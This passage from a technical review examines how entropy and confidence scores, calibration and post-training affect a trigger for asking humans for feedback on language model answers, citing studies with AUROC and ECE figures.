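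When the test questions resembled the training questions, the probes found wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On unfamiliar kinds of question, they did better by 2 to 11 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. On one set of biomedical questions, the probe predicted semantic entropy suspiciously well, and Kossen and colleagues think it may have just recognised yes–no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings. Using a probe requires access to hidden states, which most commercial interfaces don't provide.

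### Token and semantic scores miss different errors

Work from 2026 suggests that saving compute is not the only reason to use token entropy instead of semantic entropy.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that compares the token entropies of a single answer with those of all the tokens in a reference set of answers known to be correct. The method finds the share of reference tokens whose entropy is below the new answer's mean and the share whose entropy is below its maximum, then takes the square root of the product of the two shares. An answer whose mean is above 60 per cent of the reference tokens and whose maximum is above 98 per cent scores 0.77. Using both the mean and the maximum makes the score sensitive to a general rise in entropy as well as to a single spike.

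Across eight question sets and ten models, Villani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that need several samples. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, but it suggests that much of semantic entropy's advantage in earlier studies came from comparing it with weak token scores.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) examined which errors token scores and semantic entropy each miss. They tested three GPT models and Llama 3.3 70B on seven sets of tasks, sampling ten answers per question in most tests. When a model answered wrongly, its samples often all had the same meaning, which makes semantic entropy zero. This happened for 39 to 99 per cent of the wrongly answered questions, depending on the task set. Token scores still helped with many of these errors, but by those scores 21 to 56 per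 cent of them, again depending on the set, looked more certain than a typical correct answer.

The following AUROC values are for GPT-5.4, the newest model that Pawar and colleagues tested. "Graded similarity" is a variant of semantic entropy that measures how similar each pair of answers is instead of sorting the answers into groups.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token score |
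|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Questions needing several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Answers taken from a passage | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |

Standard semantic entropy is no better than guessing on three of the five tasks, partly because of how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose numerical representations were similar enough, rather than testing for entailment, and two sentences that differ in one digit have almost identical representations. Graded similarity does much better on cheques and financial summaries with the same samples, so those samples did differ, but the grouping put them together. An entailment test ought to separate "December 15, 2022" from "December 15, 2021".

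The score in the token column normally combines average token entropy with how much the model's confidence varies between samples. For GPT-5.4, it measures only the variation between samples, because the interface returned only one candidate per token, which makes the entropy part zero. On answers taken from passages, response length was the best single predictor of an error, which may reflect the task more than uncertainty.

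The opposite failure, high semantic entropy without an error, is common on ambiguous questions. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The answers 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

Combining both kinds of score works fairly well. A classifier trained on semantic and token features was best or joint best in 11 of 26 comparisons and within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20, but it needs answers that people have marked as right or wrong. On every task, at least one other method was within the margin of error of the best. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets and likewise found that their effectiveness depends on the task and the model. Choosing between token and semantic entropy based on one published average is therefore risky.

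### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording but doesn't distinguish between chance, ignorance and unclear requests. The traditional next step is to separate epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it couldn't. The standard method compares the predictions of several models, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points.

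The calculation is short. Average the models' probabilities and take the entropy of the result, which is the total uncertainty. Then compute each model's entropy separately and average those values, which gives the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part:

epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this split in 2018. The difference is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of model, that is, how much uncertainty about the answer would disappear on average if one learned which model to believe. Two models answering a yes–no question show how it works:

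| Probability of "yes", model A | Probability of "yes", model B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in every row, so a trigger based only on the entropy of that average would treat the three cases alike. In the first row, the models agree that both outcomes are equally likely. In the second, each model is certain but they contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong and a correct label would be valuable. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) explains that more training data reduces this kind of disagreement, which is why active learning often targets it.

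But both models in the first row might instead give 50/50 because neither has learned the answer. They agree, so the formula counts all their uncertainty as aleatoric, even though anyone who knew the fact could remove it. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) similarly objects that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. For example, a learner that knows nothing about a bent coin might use a collection of models in which every possible probability of heads is equally represented. Their average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the average of their separate entropies is 0.50 nats. The epistemic part is the difference, only 0.19 nats, the same as in the last row of the table, even though the learner couldn't know less about the coin.

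The formula also explains a confusing use of "aleatoric" in the literature. With only one model, the average prediction is that model's own prediction, so the epistemic part is always zero. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore classes a single model's semantic entropy as aleatoric, which here means only that the spread exists within one fixed model. Farquhar and colleagues use the same quantity to find questions whose answers the model hasn't learned. Most people would call uncertainty about the stard10 protein's function epistemic, because the protein has a definite function.

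### Why the split works poorly for language models

Training several large language models from scratch is too expensive for most purposes, so researchers usually make small changes to one model and treat the results as several models. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) trained five sets of small add-on weights for the same model, each from a different random seed, and measured how much the five versions disagreed. On trivia questions, disagreement predicted errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.50 for both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B), probably because the five versions share nearly all their weights and therefore most of their gaps in knowledge.

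Taparia and colleagues also tried to isolate unclear requests. They had another model rephrase each question five ways and computed semantic entropy over the answers. This score predicted errors on trivia questions reasonably well, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.76. They propose asking a clarifying question when this score is high, looking up the fact when the five versions of the model disagree, and changing the sampling method when repeated samples from one model disagree.

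A good trigger should match each cause to a remedy, but sensitivity to phrasing isn't the same as ambiguity. A faithful rephrasing of the question about rocks is just as ambiguous as the original, yet a model that always answers for the continental crust will output "granite" five times. A model that has learned a fact poorly may also change its answer when the phrasing changes, even though the question is clear. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the sources overlap, since an ambiguous prompt can also make repeated samples differ.

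Unclear requests don't fit neatly into the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about which crust the user meant is aleatoric because further training wouldn't remove it, but it is also epistemic because one short reply from the user would. Kirchhof and colleagues argue for similar reasons that the usual definitions contradict each other once a model can ask questions.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured how ambiguity affects the use of semantic entropy to detect errors. The error rate rose with semantic entropy on clear questions, but on ambiguous ones it was about the same whether semantic entropy was high or low. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that methods relying on disagreement between samples or models are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty.

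Uncertainty scores were also poor at identifying ambiguous questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, a set of questions that people labelled for ambiguity, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.54. The model's hidden states did better, at 0.71 to 0.73. A system that asks for clarification whenever entropy is high would therefore select ambiguous questions only slightly more often than chance.

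Adding an estimate of ambiguity improved the prediction of errors. For example, a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has can reasonably answer 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A detector using only semantic entropy gave a 73.8 per cent chance of error, and the version that also estimated ambiguity gave 0.0 per cent. The second figure is right by the study's standard, which accepts either answer, but it would be a bad reason not to ask, because a user who wanted the other number would still get the wrong one. The decision to ask a clarifying question should depend on whether the possible readings lead to different answers, and an error detector trained to accept all of those answers is trained to disregard the differences between them.

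One score that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested was meant to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It estimates mutual information by adding a model's earlier answers to the prompt and checking whether they influence its later ones, which they shouldn't if the uncertainty is aleatoric. The researchers measured how well each score worked for choosing which answers to reject, on a scale where random rejection gets 0 and rejecting every wrong answer first gets 1. For Qwen3 14B, the mutual information score got 0.01 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on trivia questions. Semantic entropy, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, got 0.42 and 0.64.

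### Re-prompting a model with its own candidates

Ahdritz and colleagues applied a similar idea to single tokens, with somewhat better results. Their assumption is that a model will adopt a suggested answer if it lacks the fact, but not if it has learned that many continuations are possible. The test works as follows:

1. Give a small model some text and note its three most probable next tokens.
2. For each candidate, build a new prompt from the text, the candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the text again.
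3. Compute the next-token entropy for each new prompt and keep the lowest value.

A hint of "Sweden" should make the model repeat that word after "Vänern is the largest lake in", and the entropy should drop sharply. The entropy should stay high after "Vänern is", because seeing one continuation in another document gives the model no reason to expect it again.

Ahdritz and colleagues first confirmed that a language model can learn this behaviour. They trained a small model on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and others whose answers changed at random every time, and marked each question as one kind or the other. When the prompt included an earlier answer, the model copied it for fixed questions and ignored it for random ones. It copied wrong answers as readily as right ones, so a model that lacks a fact may be persuaded as easily by a mistaken helper as by a correct one.

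Real text has no such marker, and nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute. They counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the large model was almost certain, and as aleatoric if the large model was uncertain too. For models from the LLaMA family reading Wikipedia articles, re-prompting separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's entropy alone. Entropy was bound to do badly here because they compared only tokens on which the small model had similar entropy. Over all tokens, the entropies of small and large models are strongly correlated.

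The method is also fragile. On Pythia, another family of models, its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54, no better than entropy's. In one comparison, leaving out the marker between documents reduced the AUROC on LLaMA from 0.68 to 0.56.

Linear probes on the small model's hidden states did far better, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.94 on LLaMA, while an ensemble of fine-tuned copies reached only 0.60 to 0.64. Training the probes requires labels from the large model. This test also left out tokens on which the large model was moderately certain. When those tokens were included, one probe's accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75 per cent.

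Because the method uses a larger model as the standard, it identifies gaps that the larger model could fill. In those cases, a system that uses the method as a trigger could consult the larger model instead of a person. The method classifies uncertainty about a fact that neither model has learned as aleatoric, although a human expert would be most useful there.

### Extrapolating to an infinitely large model

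*REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also compares models of different sizes, but tries to estimate the entropy that would remain if a model could grow without limit. Larger models in a family tend to have lower entropy on the same text. If entropy falls steeply with size, the paper attributes much of it to the models' limitations. If entropy hardly changes, the paper attributes it to the text itself.

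Suppose three models of increasing size have entropies of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.3 nats where a text is about to name a film's screenwriter, and a curve through these values levels off at 1.0, the estimate for an imaginary infinite model. At the start of a new sentence, their entropies are 3.5, 3.4 and 3.3, and the curve levels off at 3.2. The largest model has the same entropy in both places, but its *residual entropy*, the amount above the infinite model's entropy, is 2.3 nats at the screenwriter's name and 0.1 at the new sentence.

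Running a family of models for every token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained a single 70-million-parameter model to predict the curve from the text. A model this small can learn that the start of a clause usually allows many words and that a name usually doesn't, though it can't have learned how many screenwriters each film has. They found that its rough estimate was good enough to be useful.

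They use the residual entropy to control sampling. The model draws its next token only from the most probable candidates, up to a total probability of exp(−R/T), where R is the residual entropy and T is a setting that controls the trade-off between accuracy and variety. With T = 1, the limit in the example would be 0.10 at the screenwriter's name and 0.90 at the new sentence. A trigger for human feedback could instead apply a threshold to R, so that it fires at the name but not at the start of the new sentence.

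Such a trigger would probably miss unclear requests. A larger model has no better way of knowing which crust the user meant, so the entropy should level off well above zero and leave little residual. Re-prompting would probably miss them too if the larger model is also split between the two readings. Both methods are designed to ignore uncertainty that more knowledge wouldn't remove. That is sensible when choosing examples for people to label, but wrong when deciding whether to ask the user what they meant.

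The extrapolation assumes that an ideal distribution exists and that models approach it as they grow. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that even an infinitely large model might not reach it, because its training data would still be limited. If no document names the screenwriter, entropy could stay high at every model size, and the method would misclassify ignorance as free choice. The small model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual entropy of the largest model they used, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but its predictions for an infinitely large model can't be checked.

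The new method brought modest improvements. In a comparison of 100 continuations, human judges preferred it overall 29.5 per cent of the time and ordinary sampling 17 per cent, with the rest tied. On factual accuracy alone, they preferred the new method 26 per cent of the time and ordinary sampling 20.5 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference. Chang and colleagues also tested how well residual entropy detects false statements, a task closer to deciding when to ask a human. Adding it to a standard score based on token probabilities raised average performance over three datasets from 0.444 to 0.454. A simpler combination of the entropies of a large and a small model, with no extrapolation, reached 0.447.

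## Calibration: does entropy track the chance of error?

An entropy trigger works only if the model is wrong more often when its entropy is high. Studies of this question measure two properties. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones. A trigger depends mainly on discrimination, and post-training often leaves much of that intact while damaging calibration.

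### Why a trigger needs discrimination first

Calibration studies usually look at the probability of the chosen answer rather than entropy, because entropy isn't a probability of being right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call this probability confidence, and reserve "uncertainty" for the spread over all possible answers. With two options, confidence and entropy determine each other. For example, an entropy of 0.33 nats always means that one option has a probability of 90 per cent. With more options, the same confidence can occur with different entropies, but entropy usually falls as confidence rises.

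The most common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose one bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and 85 per cent of them are right. A second bin has 40 answers with an average confidence of 70 per cent, and 65 per cent of them are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

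The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Two invented models show how far it can diverge from ECE:

| Model | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% | 80% | 0.188 | 1.0 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

Model A is badly miscalibrated, because all the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are wrong. But a trigger that asks a person whenever confidence is below 95 per cent would catch every mistake and never ask unnecessarily. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can do better than asking at random.

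ECE can even hide the useful pattern in model A. If a single bin covers 90 to 100 per cent, the ECE is 0.172 and the answers in that bin look uniformly overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that researchers rarely justify theirs.

*Recalibration* adjusts a model's scores using answers marked right or wrong. Hu and colleagues list three standard methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from the score to the probability of being right, much like the regression that *AdaDec* uses to find its threshold. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores behind the model's probabilities by a constant, which makes the probabilities more even if the constant is above 1 and sharper if it is below 1.

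Isotonic regression would fix model A's scores completely by changing 99 per cent to 100 per cent and 90 per cent to zero. No such remapping can fix model B, because all its answers have the same score and would all get the same new one. Improving model B requires new information about which answers are wrong.

A score can't always separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) derives a limit for multiple-choice questions, assuming that a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6 per cent right on a hard science test with four options. Under this assumption, it knew 18.1 per cent of the answers and guessed another 20.5 per cent correctly, so over half of its right answers were lucky guesses. No score based on the model's output can separate lucky guesses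 from unlucky ones, so AUROC can't exceed 0.735. A score based on agreement between the model's repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.605, which is less poor compared with this limit than with a perfect 1.

### Calibration before and after post-training

*Base models*, which have only learned to predict text, can be well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Each option had a letter, and the paper compared the probability the model assigned to each letter with how often that letter was right. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

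Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. If the prompt doesn't list the options, a model can split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so neither figure is the probability that the answer is right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" also made calibration worse.

Kadavath and colleagues briefly studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people are likely to prefer. These models seemed miscalibrated, but adjusting a single temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. The training had apparently changed the scale of their probabilities more than the information in them.

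GPT-4 is the best-known case of post-training damaging calibration. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model was on average equally accurate on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning. But as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount, the training made its calibration worse. They also checked the public reports on nine newer model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Anyone who builds a trigger on such a model has to measure its calibration themselves.

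*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of post-training on six open models. It used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and tested each instruction-tuned model with and without its chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's).

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE, tuned with chat template |
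|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Calibration got worse in every model, even though tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and the template added another 1.1. The decline in calibration ranged from 0.05 in the larger Llama model to 0.36 in the smaller Gemma. The study doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell from these figures whether a trigger would work less well after tuning or would only need a different threshold.

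Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, and they recommend doing this when asking a model how confident it is in its own answer.

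That improvement may be weak evidence that a trigger would work better. The test covered all four options for each question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have reduced the ECE. A trigger improves only if confidence falls more for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised tuning

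Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with checkable answers, in which a program marks each answer and rewards only the right ones. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems. On one set of competition problems, its average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. Averages over five sets of maths problems changed as follows:

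| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

ECE improved because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. To isolate overconfidence, Ma and colleagues use a version of ECE that includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this got worse. (By their printed formula it could never be larger than ECE, so they presumably averaged over the answers in those bins alone.)

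The drop in AUROC matters more for a trigger, but it is small, and the same kind of training raised AUROC on three sets of programming tasks, in one case from 0.66 to 0.79. Qwen3-8B had already gone through post-training when the experiment began, so the "before" column doesn't describe a base model.

Rewarding only right answers encourages low entropy. Suppose a model can't tell which of two methods a type of problem needs, and method A is right 60 per cent of the time. If the model picks A at random for 60 per cent of these problems, it gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, of them right. If it always picks A, it gets 60 per cent right. The reward therefore favours zero entropy on problems where the model will be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

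Ma and colleagues go further and argue that the best possible strategy puts all the probability on a single right solution. That seems too strong, since a model that spreads its probability over several right solutions earns just as much reward. Training can remove this harmless variety as well as warning signs of error, even though removing the variety earns no extra reward.

Supervised fine-tuning instead minimises *log loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct text. In the same example, average log loss is lowest when the model gives method A a probability of exactly 0.6. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) use this argument in *Know When You're Wrong* to explain why supervised fine-tuning should restore calibration. They tested it on Qwen3-4B, whose final training stage was reinforcement learning.

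They gave separate copies of the model more training of three kinds on the same data. One of these, preference optimisation, trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For tasks with fixed labels, confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the others. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These are averages over seven tasks:

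| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preference optimisation | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised tuning clearly did best, improving both AUROC and ECE. Recalibrating the old scores would be unlikely to improve both, so the model must have learned something about which of its answers were wrong. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice at judging the model's own answers. It is unclear whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks, where Xie and colleagues warn that confidence may be unreliable.

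The paper also uses these scores to decide when the model should look up documents for a trivia question, which is much like deciding when to ask a person. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.90 only increased the share of questions that led to a lookup from 21.5 to 30.6 per cent, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the share ranged from 1.6 to 83.5 per cent across thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90.

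Calibration therefore made the workload much easier to control but had less effect on which questions the system selected. Looking up 21.5 per cent of questions raised the original model's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, and looking up 19.4 per cent raised the fine-tuned model's by 8.3.

### Entropy in reasoning models

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, concluded that advanced post-training makes entropy a good signal of confidence, which seems to contradict all this. They averaged token entropy over a model's first attempt at a problem, of up to 8,192 tokens, and compared right and wrong attempts. The table below gives their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Entropy is in bits, and the last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

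| Model | Mean entropy, right | Mean entropy, wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.403 | 0.558 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.864 | 1.025 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.242 | 0.255 | 0.19 |

If entropy follows bell curves of equal width, these differences correspond to an AUROC of about 0.7 for the first three models and 0.55 for Llama, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sharma and Chopra attribute the signal to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the first three models had gone through and Llama hadn't. They found larger differences on competition maths, up to 1.95 standard deviations, but each of those tests had only 30 problems. GPT-OSS 120B got 86 per cent of one test right on its first attempt, which leaves about four wrong answers to compare.

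Although Sharma and Chopra call this "confidence calibration", they measured discrimination. A model can be far too confident overall and still have somewhat higher entropy when it is wrong. For example, the model that Ma and colleagues trained was overconfident but still had an AUROC of 0.749. So these results don't conflict on whether entropy can be useful in these models.

The evidence that reinforcement learning creates the signal is weak. Llama 3.3 70B also differs from the other models in size, design and training data. When Xie and colleagues compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning, AUROC hardly changed. But that model had already been through one round of reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of the first round.

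How well entropy tracks error also depends on where in the response one measures it. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning, along with models from two other families. Within a single model, the AUROC for the entropy of the answer tokens alone ranged from 0.389, which is worse than chance, to 0.803, depending on the questions. This is probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it down, so entropy is low at that point whether the answer is right or wrong.

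Althoubi also reports that a higher probability of the answer tokens predicts correctness in Qwen3-8B when reasoning is off, but error when it is on. The evidence is that the probability's weight changes sign in a formula that combines six signals. A signal can get a negative weight just because it overlaps with the others, so this doesn't prove that the probability would be misleading if used alone to decide when to ask for feedback. Entropy over the final answers from separate attempts was much steadier, with an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, but it requires running the model eight times.

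*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that reasons about images. The entropy of the answer detected false positives with an AUROC of 0.39 on one benchmark and 0.73 on another. On the first, where it failed, the model was more confident in positive answers than in negative ones, whether or not they were right. The entropy of the reasoning did better on both benchmarks, at 0.53 and 0.77. *ERR+* (2026) likewise reports that, on maths problems, entropy drops more sharply during correct reasoning than during incorrect reasoning.

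Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, draw a distinction that explains some of the disagreement. A score can identify which questions a model is likely to get wrong, or which of several answers to the same question are wrong. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once, and its certainty is equally high for all ten easy answers and equally low for all ten hard ones. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

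In all five reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested, certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS 20B, certainty was close to chance at separating answers to the same question, but it still somewhat separated easy questions from hard ones. Sharma and Chopra found a useful signal in the same model because they compared answers to different questions.

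This mostly suits asking a person for feedback, because the decision is usually which questions to hand over. Zhou and colleagues also found that information about a question's difficulty appears early in the response, so it might be possible to ask before the model finishes. Choosing the best of several answers is harder, and the information for doing so is weaker and concentrated near the end of the response.

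### Entropy calibration in long texts

A story or an article has no single right answer, so calibration needs a different definition. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as *entropy calibrated* if its average entropy per token while it generates text equals its average log loss per token on text that people wrote.

A model's average entropy would equal its average log loss on human text if its probabilities matched human writing exactly, because entropy is the average log loss the model would have on text drawn from its own probabilities. Suppose people continue a sentence with either of two words equally often. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 nats and an average log loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives one word 0.99 and the other 0.01 is overconfident, with an entropy of only 0.06 nats but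 an average log loss of 2.31 nats.

Cao and colleagues tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming solutions. Entropy started close to the log loss on human text but rose as the models wrote more, while the log loss stayed flat or fell slightly. The base models were therefore too uncertain in long texts, whereas post-training tends to make models overconfident.

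This happens because errors accumulate. During training, a model always predicts the next token of text that someone else wrote, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own output. Eventually it picks a rare token that leads to an unfamiliar context, where its predictions become less certain and further odd choices become more likely.

To estimate how much scale should help, Cao and colleagues analyse a simple imaginary model that derails whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. They assume that the *i*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α. For a large number of training tokens *m*, the probability of derailing at each step is then proportional to

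m^(1/α − 1)

For code, α is about 1.5, so ten times as much training data cuts this probability by roughly half. For prose, α is close to 1. If α is 1.1, ten times as much data cuts the probability by only a fifth, because more text keeps introducing new rare tokens.

Real models improved at roughly the predicted rates. The gap between entropy and log loss scaled as model size to the power of about −0.3 for code and −0.05 for prose. Making a model ten times larger therefore about halves the gap on code but reduces it by only 11 per cent on prose.

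Instruction tuning and lower sampling temperatures reduce entropy, which lets assistants write long, coherent texts. But both also increase the log loss on human text, and the largest instruction-tuned models even had too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that one could correct entropy without increasing log loss by adjusting each token's probability according to the predicted entropy of the text that would follow. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and candidate token.

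A fixed entropy threshold will trigger requests for help more often as a base model's text gets longer. Some of these requests are worthwhile because the text is getting worse, and a person who rewrites a strange passage also gives the model better text to continue from. An instruction-tuned model might hardly ever reach the same threshold. Entropy calibration compares averages over many texts, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have the same entropy for true and false statements.

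### When to refit the threshold

Sharma and Chopra found no threshold that works across models and tasks. Their simplest rule sets the threshold at the mean entropy of a model's correct answers, which on GPQA Diamond is 0.403 bits for Qwen3 30B and 0.864 bits for GPT-OSS 20B. If entropies are normally distributed with the spreads they report, using Qwen's threshold on GPT-OSS 20B would trigger requests for feedback on about 97 per cent of its correct answers, and using GPT-OSS 20B's threshold on Qwen would miss about 92 per cent of Qwen's wrong answers.

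The same problem affects confidence scores. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that 93 per cent of GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right when it gave them an average probability of 0.96. At a similar probability, only 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers were right. Althoubi fitted a combination of signals to one family of models and applied it to another. It usually ranked answers nearly as well as before, but calibration could get much worse. On Olmo 3, a combination fitted to Gemma 3 had an expected calibration error of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted to Olmo 3 itself. A threshold chosen for one model therefore probably won't suit another, even if the signals still rank answers well.

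The same model can also need a new threshold for a new task. Qwen3 30B's right answers had a mean entropy of 0.244 bits on one set of competition maths problems and 0.403 bits on the science questions. The kind of text may explain part of such a difference. Zhou and colleagues found that models are more certain about digits, symbols and punctuation than about words, and more certain about the later pieces of a word than about its first. An answer full of equations can therefore have lower average entropy than one in prose without being more likely to be right.

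Sampling temperature needs the most care, because it can change the order of the scores as well as their size. Suppose that at one position two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, while at another position one token has 0.45 and fifty-five others have 0.01 each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one:

| Position | Entropy at temperature 1 | Entropy at temperature 0.5 |
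|---|---|---|
| Two equal tokens | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| One leading token and fifty-five others | 2.89 nats | 0.23 nats |

Suppose a model has many options at one position and two at another. At temperature 1, a threshold of 1 nat triggers a request only at the position with many options. At temperature 0.5, the same threshold triggers no requests, and lowering it to 0.5 nats triggers one only at the position with two options. Computing entropy before applying the temperature avoids this reversal. But temperature also affects which tokens the model picks, and its later predictions depend on those tokens, so the threshold still needs checking.

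Refitting requires answers from the new setting that someone has marked right or wrong. AUROC should be checked first, since no threshold will help if it is close to 0.5. Sharma and Chopra suggest that five to ten examples are enough to estimate the mean entropy of right answers. For Qwen3 30B on the science questions, ten right answers would give a standard error of 0.07 bits, nearly half the gap between the mean entropies of right and wrong answers, so a larger sample would be safer. Their rule was designed to decide when a model can stop reasoning. If used to decide when to ask a person, it would send that person about half of the right answers.

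## Confident errors, which an entropy trigger misses

Even when most wrong answers have higher entropy than right ones, a few can have very low entropy. These *confident errors* limit how reliable a system can become by asking for help, because an entropy threshold low enough to catch them would also send almost every right answer to a person.

### Coverage and selective risk

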